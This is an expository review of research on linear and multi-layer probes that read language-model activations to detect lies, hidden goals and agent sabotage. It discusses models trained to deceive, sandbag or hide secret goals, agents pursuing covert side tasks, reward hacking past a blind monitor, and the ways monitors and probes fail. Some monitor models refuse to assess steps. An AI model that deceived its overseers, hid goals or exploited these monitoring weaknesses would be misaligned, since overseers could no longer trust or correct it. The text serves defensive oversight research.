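An overseer who suspects that a model represents its own answer as false has a reason to read an intermediate layer. If the model is about to write a false answer, its last layers have to favour the false token, but an earlier layer may still represent the true one. This hypothesis could be wrong in at least two ways. The model may never compute the true answer when it is going to write something else, or the last layer may represent the true answer alongside the false one, where an overseer could read it.

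### Searching for the truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method for an overseer who doesn't know the right answers. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) writes each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and collects the model's vector for each version. It subtracts the average "Yes" vector from the first group and the average "No" vector from the second, so that the probe can't simply read the last word. A linear probe then gives the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two versions are true, and training minimises

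L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when the probe assigns a low probability to at least one of the versions. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both assignments and kept the more accurate one.

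Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to push the models into further errors. This had little effect on most models. In UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is an early sign that a model can represent the truth while its output gets worse, though it comes from only one model. It is also little evidence about which layers work best, because CCS read the last layer by default and the paper reports only that middle layers sometimes worked best.

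CCS can find the wrong feature. Suppose every prompt mentions what Anna thinks the answer is. In each pair, exactly one version agrees with Anna, so a probe that detects agreement with her can get a loss near zero without tracking the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS relies on knowledge being the most salient feature left after the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, which may not be the case.

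### Models trained to err when Bob is in the prompt

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the cleanest test of the hypothesis in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so given "23 + 45 = 78", the model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob.

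Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 fine-tuned models. The datasets covered arithmetic, geography, book authors, science questions, product reviews and logical inference. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, so the changes to the weights were small.

Before running the experiments, they wrote down three possibilities for what the model represents. It might represent only what the person in the prompt would answer, in which case an overseer would have nothing to find. It might represent each person's answer in every context. Or it might represent the truth, or some typical person's view, in every context and adjust its output to fit.

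To tell these apart, they trained linear probes on prompts with Alice, where the model's answer and the truth agree, so a probe can succeed by detecting either one. They then applied the same probes to prompts with Bob, where the two differ. In a harder version, they trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, which imitates an overseer who can check only simple answers. Each experiment used up to 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples.

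They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. In the harder test, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap.

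| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, last prompt token | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means, last prompt token | 76% | 69% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |

A difference-in-means probe uses the average vector of the true examples minus the average vector of the false ones as its weights, without the usual training. Contrast pairs are the two versions of each question that CCS uses, but here they are labeled.

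All the probes mostly tracked the truth when the model's output did not, which rules out the first of the three possibilities for these models. CCS did worse than the probes trained with labels. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, including Bob's, it recovered only 15% of the gap on Bob's hard questions, so being able to train without labels brought no direct benefit.

### Why the middle layers transferred better

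These results come from layers chosen by a rule, because the outcome depended on depth. Probes on early layers detected little, while the outputs of probes on middle layers usually still matched the truth in Bob's contexts. Results from later layers were less predictable, and some probes' outputs matched Bob's false answers instead.

The fine-tuned models still represented the truth in their last layer, however. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe there on Bob's prompts with correct labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's contexts. The probes trained on Alice's prompts failed because those prompts gave them no way to learn to separate the truth from the upcoming answer.

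A small example shows how this can happen. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let o be 1 if the model is about to answer "True" and −1 if it is about to answer "False". Suppose that a late layer's vector is (t, 3o). In Alice's contexts, t and o are always equal, so both entries predict the label perfectly. A penalty on squared weights favours the larger entry, and the probe's weights end up in the ratio 1 to 3. When Bob rejects a true statement, t is 1 and o is −1, and the score is proportional to

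1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8

so the probe repeats Bob's error. If a middle layer's vector is (t, 0.2o), the same training gives a score proportional to 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and the probe reports the truth.

Mallen and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the layer that uses only trusted data. It takes the earliest layer l for which

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUROC − 0.5)

on held-out examples of the kind that the probe trained on. If the best layer reaches 0.90, the rule selects the first layer that reaches 0.88. A layer sweep on the same data would often choose a later layer, where the probe might be reading the upcoming answer. But Mallen and colleagues designed the rule partly because their own results favoured middle layers, so its scores on those same models may be somewhat optimistic.

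The probes were also sensitive to prompt wording. In Mistral 7B, replacing one prompt format with a mixture of at least ten cut the average share recovered from 63% to 41%. Logistic regression on contrast pairs dropped only from 87% to 83%, while CCS fell from 67% to about zero.

Whether Bob's answers resemble lies is also debatable. Four of the datasets contain questions of the form "Does Bob think that Paris is in the Northern hemisphere?" Answering "No" isn't dishonest if Bob is a character who gets such things wrong. Mallen and colleagues point out a more serious gap, which is that they trained the probes in contexts where the model used the truth to answer. A deceptive model might always rely on another feature, such as what its overseer will believe, that matches the truth on every question the overseer can check.

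Later work has tried to recover secrets other than true or false answers. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word from the activations, partly with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate layer to show which tokens the model would predict from that layer. Methods that used only the model's text also worked, so reading the activations was helpful but not necessary in this case.

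### Probes for deception

A false answer is deceptive only if the model could have given a true one and is misleading someone. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested a probe for deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Their main training set paired factual statements with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and a second set used simple role-playing scenarios. They applied the probe to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations at layer 22 of 80 (28% depth).

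The tests included scenarios where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this too weak to be a robust defence. One reason for caution is that ordinary chat is easy to distinguish from deception. The probe may score an honest answer about a suspicious trade as much more deceptive than a recipe, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in the situations the probe is meant to monitor.

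In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) measured how probe accuracy changes with depth. They asked six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, including two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, to argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They then used a logistic probe on the final token to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model and declined slightly afterward. The small decline suggests that the last layer kept most of the accessible information about whether the argument was deceptive.

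Model size mattered more. Probes stayed below 70% accuracy in the smallest models, but reached about 80% in the ordinary 7- and 14-billion-parameter models and 90% in the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Small models were worse at producing deceptive arguments on request, so part of the trend could come from the quality of the examples, even though Boxo and colleagues filtered out arguments that didn't follow the instructions.

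They then counted the directions involved. After training a probe with weights w, they removed the part of every vector that lies along w, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for the 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 for two of the larger ones.

The result shows that deleting one probe's direction doesn't necessarily hide the feature from the next probe. It doesn't show that the larger models have 100 mechanisms for deception. Suppose that deceptive and honest arguments differ by the same amount in two entries of the vector, and the first probe uses only the first entry. Removing that entry leaves the second one intact, so the count rises to two even though both entries may carry a single feature.

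The best depth probably varies with the behaviour too. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best layer for detection is later for more complex behaviours, so neither 28% nor two-thirds depth is a safe default.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

An overseer may have to train a probe on lies that researchers requested and then use it to detect lies that nobody requested. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared these two kinds of lies in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt contained a scenario and a relevant fact. Some prompts instructed the model to be honest or deceptive, and others only gave it an incentive to deceive. The probes read layer 35, about 44% of the way through the model.

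| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98.0% | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93.4% | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89.3% | 0.918 |

The last row is closest to the overseer's position. Its AUROC of 0.918 means that the probe ranks 8.2% of pairs incorrectly, more than four times the 1.9% for a probe trained on spontaneous examples. The 0.918 is also the result for the best combination of token positions, training the probe at the last prompt token and applying it to the response, which an overseer without spontaneous examples would not have known to choose.

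Probes trained on instructed examples did poorly on spontaneous responses when they also had to name the type of deception. They correctly classified 16.4% of fabrications, 39.3% of omissions and 99.5% of honest responses. Random guessing among the three categories would correctly classify about 33% of each.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that learns to find them also finds the more obvious ones. Another explanation is that the instructed examples were labeled by their instructions, so a probe could get a perfect score on them by detecting whether the prompt told the model to deceive. Spontaneous prompts contain no such instruction.

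### Control tasks and selectivity

A good score on held-out examples can come from the target feature, from a correlate of it, or from the probe's own ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed the random-label check for memorisation. They studied probes that label every word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. There is no grammar to learn in these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They define

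selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose an overseer has 1,000 true and false statements about 50 cities. For the control task, a coin toss assigns each city the label "true" or "false", and all statements about that city take its label. A linear probe tested on new statements about the same cities might score 90% on the real labels and 62% on the random ones, a selectivity of 28 points. If a larger probe scores 92% and 89%, its selectivity is only 3 points. Its 92% is weaker evidence that the model represents truth, because the larger probe can learn almost any rule about city names.

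Hewitt and Liang found that two probes on ELMo predicted parts of speech about equally well but differed in selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real task and on a control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout did not reliably raise it.

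Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 compared with 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify each word, which helps a probe memorise labels.

That explanation also shows a weakness in the measure, because control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random word labels, although other tests in the paper had indicated that this probe was the most selective.

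Researchers still use control tasks, adapting the labels to the confound they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a vector from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

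A probe can have high selectivity because it detects something that correlates with the target property in the training data. In such cases, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property itself. Suppose every deceptive example includes the instruction "lie". A probe that has learned to detect this instruction, and nothing about deception, gets 100% on the real labels and about 50% on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, is about 50 points.

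### Held-out situations

To expose such a correlate, an overseer has to test the probe on data that lacks it. Held-out examples from the training dataset don't work, because they contain the same correlates. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* recommends test sets that differ from the training data as much as the deployment data will.

Merrill and Srivastava (2026) ran a demanding version of this test in *The Point of No Return*. They placed four reasoning models in five situations where deception is advantageous but no one asks for it: a bluffing game, guiding someone through a maze, recommending investments, selling a used car and negotiating a job offer. The state of each situation determines whether a response counts as deceptive, so no judge is needed.

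Researchers wanted to find the moment when a model becomes committed to deceiving. For a given sentence in the model's reasoning, they kept everything up to that sentence, sampled 50 continuations and calculated the share that ended in deception. They counted a sentence as a commitment point if it raised the share by more than 30 percentage points, for instance from 20% to 60%. They then trained classifiers on four situations and tested whether they could find these points in the fifth.

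Classifiers based on the words of the reasoning did little better than chance, with an AUROC of at most 0.544. Those based on the final layer's vector reached 0.645 to 0.714, depending on the model. Those based on attention reached up to 0.729. They used summaries, pooled over all layers, of where attention went, how concentrated it was and how both changed between sentences. The activations therefore contain a signal that carries over between situations and does not depend on particular words.

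These scores are far below the 0.98 for spontaneous deception in Luikham's experiments, but Luikham's probes classified responses, while Merrill and Srivastava's had to identify the sentence where the odds changed. Their activation classifiers also used only the final layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether an intermediate layer would transfer better. Some of the labels are crude too. In the maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model made a mistake.

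A probe can also fail just because it is read at a different token position. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) studied monitors during training runs in which models learned to reward hack, or earn reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. One monitor was a probe that had passed an offline check at one token position. At the position used in training, its score stayed around one in a billion from the first recorded step to step 120, and every run with the probe ended in reward hacking. Because the score was that low from the start, the probe was never informative at that position, and the models had not learned to evade it. An overseer who trusted the score would have concluded that the models were behaving well throughout those 120 steps.

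### Changing the activations

To test whether the model uses the feature that a probe reads, researchers change the activations and observe the output. The most common intervention, steering, adds a multiple of a direction d to the residual stream while the model writes:

h' = h + αd

If d represents deception and the model uses it, a positive α should increase deception and a negative α should reduce it. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so the experiment also needs random directions of the same length for comparison.

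Luikham's results show why steering experiments need random directions as a control. In scenarios where the model had spontaneously fabricated something, steering against fabrication made it honest in 96.6% of cases with a direction derived from instructed examples, 86.2% with one derived from spontaneous examples, and 35% with random directions. The real directions clearly had a specific effect, but without the control, about a third of the change would have been mistaken for evidence of it. The number of scenarios was small, so the exact rates are uncertain.

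Detection and steering worked best at different token positions. Directions from the last prompt token steered best, but a probe for spontaneous deception at that token had an AUROC of only 0.604, and response tokens were better for detection. Mallen and colleagues found something similar across layers. Probes were most reliable in the middle layers, but reversing a probe's direction there had relatively little effect on the output.

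Merrill and Srivastava replaced the output of selected attention heads with the output from an honest continuation of the same reasoning. When they selected heads using only the bluffing game, the replacement lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence in the other four situations by 31% to 77%, depending on the model. The selected heads made up 0.8% to 8.3% of the total, and replacing the same number of randomly chosen heads usually had an effect below 15%.

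Even a large effect may not concern deception in the overseer's sense. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, told Qwen3-4B to keep a word hidden and counted it as deceptive if it did. Suppressing ten internal features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had originally hidden it. Amplifying them made it hide the word in only 21% of the cases where it had originally revealed it, and reveal the word in half of the cases where it had originally hidden it. The features clearly affect secrecy, but the model was also following instructions when it kept the word hidden.

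### A readable feature that does not govern behaviour

A probe can be perfectly accurate even when its direction is useless for steering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 of 26 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

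Galeone and colleagues then tried to use the signal to make the model refuse. A difference-in-means direction also detected the invented things perfectly, but adding it to the residual stream made the model refuse less often. A second direction, built from the output weights of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40%.

The cosine similarity between this second direction and one that promotes refusal was 0.12, so the two were nearly perpendicular (about 83 degrees apart). In four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the similarity was between 0.12 and 0.20.

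The small cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, as Galeone and colleagues acknowledge. The cosine between two directions that both detected invented things almost perfectly was only 0.11. Llama-3.2-1B had the same near-perpendicular geometry, yet refused all the questions about invented things. The experiments on behaviour are more convincing. The refusal direction, which does affect the output, detected invented things with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

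Galeone and colleagues also report a partial repair, rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal. Refusals of questions about subtle fabrications, such as an invented treaty, rose from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. But this test compared the rotated direction only with no steering. In an earlier trial with 20 invented things, the model refused 85% of questions with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one, a difference of one question.

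The perfect AUROC may partly reflect how unusual the names are. The length of a name's input vector, before any layer has processed it, separated invented things from real ones with 83% accuracy. Galeone and colleagues reply that the model also distinguishes obscure real things from well-known ones, which suggests that it represents how much it knows. But obscure names are also rarer in text, so this doesn't fully rule out the simpler explanation.

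*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found an even stronger separation between detection and correction. Its probes detected hallucinations, but steering along the probes' directions corrected none of them in any architecture or size tested. The paper concludes that a system using such a probe needs another way to handle flagged answers, such as declining to answer or looking up documents.

An overseer who only wants to flag suspicious answers can use a probe whose direction has no effect on the output, as long as the direction still correlates in deployment with what the probe is meant to detect. Mallen and colleagues found mixed evidence for the argument that features which cause the output should be more reliable under distribution shift. Reversing difference-in-means directions changed the models' answers far more than reversing logistic regression directions did. The difference-in-means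 probes also transferred better from easy questions to hard ones, but slightly worse from Alice's truthful answers to Bob's false ones, which is the shift that matters most for catching a lie.

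## Detectors that read several layers at once

An overseer who can't tell which layer to probe can read several at once. This may also detect a feature that can't be read from any single layer. However, a probe that reads several layers has more weights to fit and more ways to learn something that only correlates with lying.

### Averaging one probe per layer

The simplest design trains a separate probe on each of n layers and averages their outputs:

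s(x) = (1/n) Σ_l σ(s_l(x))

Here s_l(x) is the score from layer l's probe, and σ is the S-shaped curve that turns a score into a probability. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) use this as the simplest of their four detectors in *Telling FIBS*, with linear probes at six depths. They drop any layer whose training loss stays above 0.6, compared with a loss of 0.69 for a constant guess. All six layers met this threshold in their final probes.

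Averaging across layers cancels some of their errors, but not much if the errors are strongly correlated. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of 0.75, as in the earlier layer-sweep examples, averaging six layers reduces the typical error by only 11%.

Averaging the outputs of single-layer probes also misses information that can only be recovered by comparing layers. Suppose the label y is plus or minus 1, layer A outputs y + n, and layer B outputs n, where n is standard normal noise. A probe on A is right 84% of the time. A probe on B is no better than chance, so averaging it in doesn't help. A probe that reads both layers can subtract B's output from A's and recover y exactly. This is realistic in a transformer, because the difference between the residual stream at two layers is whatever the modules between them added.

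### Concatenating the layers

Concatenation gives one linear probe all the layers' vectors joined end to end, so it can do that subtraction. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built such a probe at Anthropic to catch users who try to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At token t it computes

z_t = w·[h_(1,t); h_(2,t); …; h_(L,t)] + b

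from all L layers of the model that is writing the answer.

The training labels cover whole conversations, but the probe has to judge each token while the model is still writing. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over a window of 16 tokens, giving z̄_t, and weight the loss at each position by

q_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_k exp(z̄_k)

Suppose a harmful conversation has an innocent opening that scores −4 and a harmful passage that scores 4. The opening gets a weight of about 0.0003, so training barely pushes the probe to flag it. In a harmless conversation, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, so training corrects it strongly. Both training changes reduced the number of attacks that got through, and combining them worked best.

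The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to break the safeguards. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that used every layer. Probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe of this kind passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%.

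This is good evidence that using all the layers can help when training data is plentiful, since the probe had enough data that more examples no longer improved it. It is weaker evidence about latent features, such as an unstated belief that contradicts the model's answer, because a dangerous recipe is visible in the text.

Nor does concatenation protect a probe from a misleading training set. In the earlier example of a model that errs for Bob, a middle layer had the vector (t, 0.2o) and a late layer had (t, 3o), where t was the truth and o the upcoming answer. On Alice's prompts t and o are always equal, so a penalised probe on all four numbers gets weights in the ratio 1 : 0.2 : 1 : 3. When Bob rejects a true statement, t is 1 and o is −1, and the score is proportional to

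1 − 0.04 + 1 − 9 = −7.04

The probe repeats Bob's error, although a probe on the middle layer alone would have reported the truth.

### Attention across layers at one token

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed weights with attention. Its method, CLAP, treats the vectors from every layer at the last token of a response as a sequence, as if each vector were a word. A learned matrix first shrinks each vector to 128 numbers. One or two small transformer layers then combine information across the vectors, and a linear classifier uses the output at an added summary token. The detector for Llama 7B has about a million parameters.

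CLAP was tested on five language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and one of multi-step reasoning problems. When both probes were trained and tested on each model's most probable response, CLAP's AUROC averaged 0.788, compared with 0.775 for a linear probe on the last layer.

In a more demanding experiment, Suresh and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, using 20 pairs of datasets. They compared CLAP with linear probes on single layers, including the layer that did best on held-out data from the training domain. CLAP's AUROC was on average 3.9% higher than the last layer's but only 1.4% higher than the chosen layer's, and for Llama 3.1 8B the chosen layer's was higher than CLAP's. Selecting one layer with ordinary validation data would therefore have achieved most of CLAP's improvement over the last layer.

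A majority vote over all the layers usually did worse than the chosen layer's probe alone. A vote gives every layer equal influence, including those whose probes barely work, and discards each probe's confidence.

Attention also had little advantage over concatenation. On Llama 7B, a probe that concatenated all the layers' vectors scored 0.831 and 0.871 on the two sets of factual questions, slightly above the 0.820 and 0.866 of the larger CLAP model. Suresh and colleagues argue that attention helps on unfamiliar data. They compared CLAP with a concatenation probe of similar size, training both on each set of factual questions and testing them on questions about cities. CLAP led by 0.006 and 0.014, less than the variation between random seeds, and every score was below 0.6, not far from chance.

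### Attention across layers and tokens

CLAP reads only one token, so it may miss evidence in other tokens. Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI built two detectors that read every token in the last user message and the last reply, at six layers spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth.

Their axial probe arranges the activations in a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. It shrinks each vector to 256 numbers and applies four attention blocks. Each block applies attention first along the tokens, with each token using only earlier ones, and then along the layers. Handling the two directions separately saves computation. With 100 tokens and six layers, attention between all cells would compare 600² = 360,000 pairs, while the axial version compares 6 × 100² + 100 × 6² = 63,600.

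The other detector, early-fusion covariance (EFC), doesn't use attention. It joins the six layers' vectors at each token and projects them to 64 numbers. A classifier then receives the average of these numbers over the tokens and features of their covariance. The covariance measures how the numbers vary together from token to token, so it keeps some information that averaging loses. For example, a feature that is +1 at one token and −1 at another averages to zero, but its variance is 1.

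### 163,016 labelled transcripts

Detectors with millions of parameters need many labeled examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Each label records whether the transcript contains a knowing falsehood, which they define as a statement that the model believes to be false. This definition does not consider intent, and it excludes statements that are true but misleading.

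To label belief at this scale, they rely mostly on contextual falsehoods, where the transcript contains the contrary evidence. If a tool reports that a test failed and the assistant tells the user that it passed, the label is the same whichever model's activations the probe reads. Some examples contradict well-known facts instead. About 76% of the transcripts take an existing conversation and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a true or false reply. The original answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting that something in the conversation is false.

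Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced the labels exactly and controlled for transcript length. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, but they checked them against another language model, Claude Fable 5. They also acknowledge that most of the settings are artificial and that only 5.5% of the transcripts include the model's reasoning. Other models wrote nearly all of the text, so the probes mostly learn from a model's activations as it reads lies that another model wrote.

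### Catching sabotage by agents

The main test was whether these probes could detect when an agent had started working on a secret side task. In SHADE-Arena, an agent gets an ordinary job, such as paying back friends after a holiday. In half of the runs, its instructions also contain a secret side task, such as sending money to someone else. A judge model marks the first step that works towards the side task. That step and all later ones count as positive, while earlier steps and all steps of honest runs count as negative. This design is sensible because a probe that only detected the secret instruction would wrongly flag the innocent steps at the start.

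After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They scored the step by the difference between the probe's output after "No." and its output after "Yes." The model has to process the question with both answers, which takes some extra computation that Anthropic's probe doesn't need.

On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions without its reasoning. On BashArena, a set of system-administration jobs with similar side tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The advantage was larger at a strict threshold of 1% false positives, where EFC flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than Kimi K3 did as the monitor.

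Some commercial models did poorly because they refused to assess steps. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, refused to assess about half of Qwen's bad steps on SHADE-Arena. But GPT-6.1 Sol slightly outperformed the best probe on SHADE-Arena runs by Kimi K3, catching 65.1% of bad steps at about 1% false positives.

On the larger models other than Kimi K3, the four probes were within 0.05 AUROC of one another. The table shows their AUROC on Kimi K3 and the share of bad steps they caught on SHADE-Arena at a 1% false positive rate. The MLP ensemble is the per-layer average with a small nonlinear network in place of each linear probe.

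| Probe | Tokens read | Parameters (Kimi K3) | AUROC, Kimi K3 | Caught, Kimi K3 | Caught, Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | one | 43,000 | 0.89 | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| MLP ensemble | one | 11.0 million | 0.94 | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| EFC | last two messages | 5.5 million | 0.98 | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Axial | last two messages | 8.1 million | 0.98 | 61.2% | 29.9% |

All four probes on Kimi K3 read the same six layers, but EFC and the axial probe read many more tokens than the ensembles and combine what they read differently. The gap between the two groups therefore doesn't measure the value of layer mixing. One way to measure it would be to compare an axial probe on one layer with an axial probe on six, using the same tokens.

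The number of parameters doesn't explain the gap either, since the MLP ensemble has the most. Tuning may explain part of it, because Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings on Qwen3.5-397B, and for the MLP ensemble these were only sixth best of 32 on Kimi K3. On Nemotron-3 Ultra the order reverses, and the linear ensemble catches about 50% more bad steps than EFC or the axial probe. The wide-span probes are a good choice on Kimi K3, but the results don't show that they are better in general.

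The clearest advantage of the wide-span probes may be that their thresholds work better on new data. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. On Kimi K3, all four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98. But with thresholds set in advance on FIBS to give 5% false positives, EFC and the axial probe flagged every deceptive answer, while the MLP ensemble flagged 43% and the linear ensemble 17%. None flagged an honest answer. An overseer would have needed examples of the new kind of lie to correct the ensembles' thresholds.

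Increasing the training data from 39,000 transcripts to about 153,000 also raised the average AUROC of all four probes on each of the three largest models, although three of these 12 gains could have been due to chance.

### The dispute over hidden goals

Lies about a secret goal can be harder to detect than an agent's sabotage, because sabotage leaves traces in the agent's actions, while a model that denies having a secret goal may write exactly what an honest model would. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on such lies at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?*. They trained 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw for study. One kind assumes that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

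A model trained to repeat a false sentence may have come to believe it, or may just produce it by reflex, and in either case it isn't lying. To confirm that their models were lying, Cooney and colleagues checked that each one stated its hidden behaviour in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They admit that this is partly circular, because verifying a belief is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method already detects.

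On ordinary models prompted to lie, the detectors that read activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained organisms, these medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The best of these detectors was the paper's own Did-You-Lie probe, which reads one layer at one token. A language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, partly because the organisms had been selected for stating their goals there.

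They also found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive responses the probe caught at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%, so the previous section's figures for that probe are probably too high.

Hollinsworth and colleagues replied with axial probes trained on FIBS. They tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and an eighth of their own, which steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. They removed the chain of thought, appended "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared false denials of a model's own goal with true denials of other goals. The self-report column uses only the model's output probabilities for "No" and "Yes", without a probe.

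| Hidden behaviour | Axial probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Lies the probe caught at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Protects animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
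| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms at maths | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they use different measures. If a probe gives every lie a score of 0.4 and every honest answer a score of 0.2, its AUROC is 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it flags nothing and its balanced accuracy is 0.50. Measured by AUROC, Cooney and colleagues' own probe had a median of 0.75, well above chance. The best result in the reply also comes from the model organism that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained.

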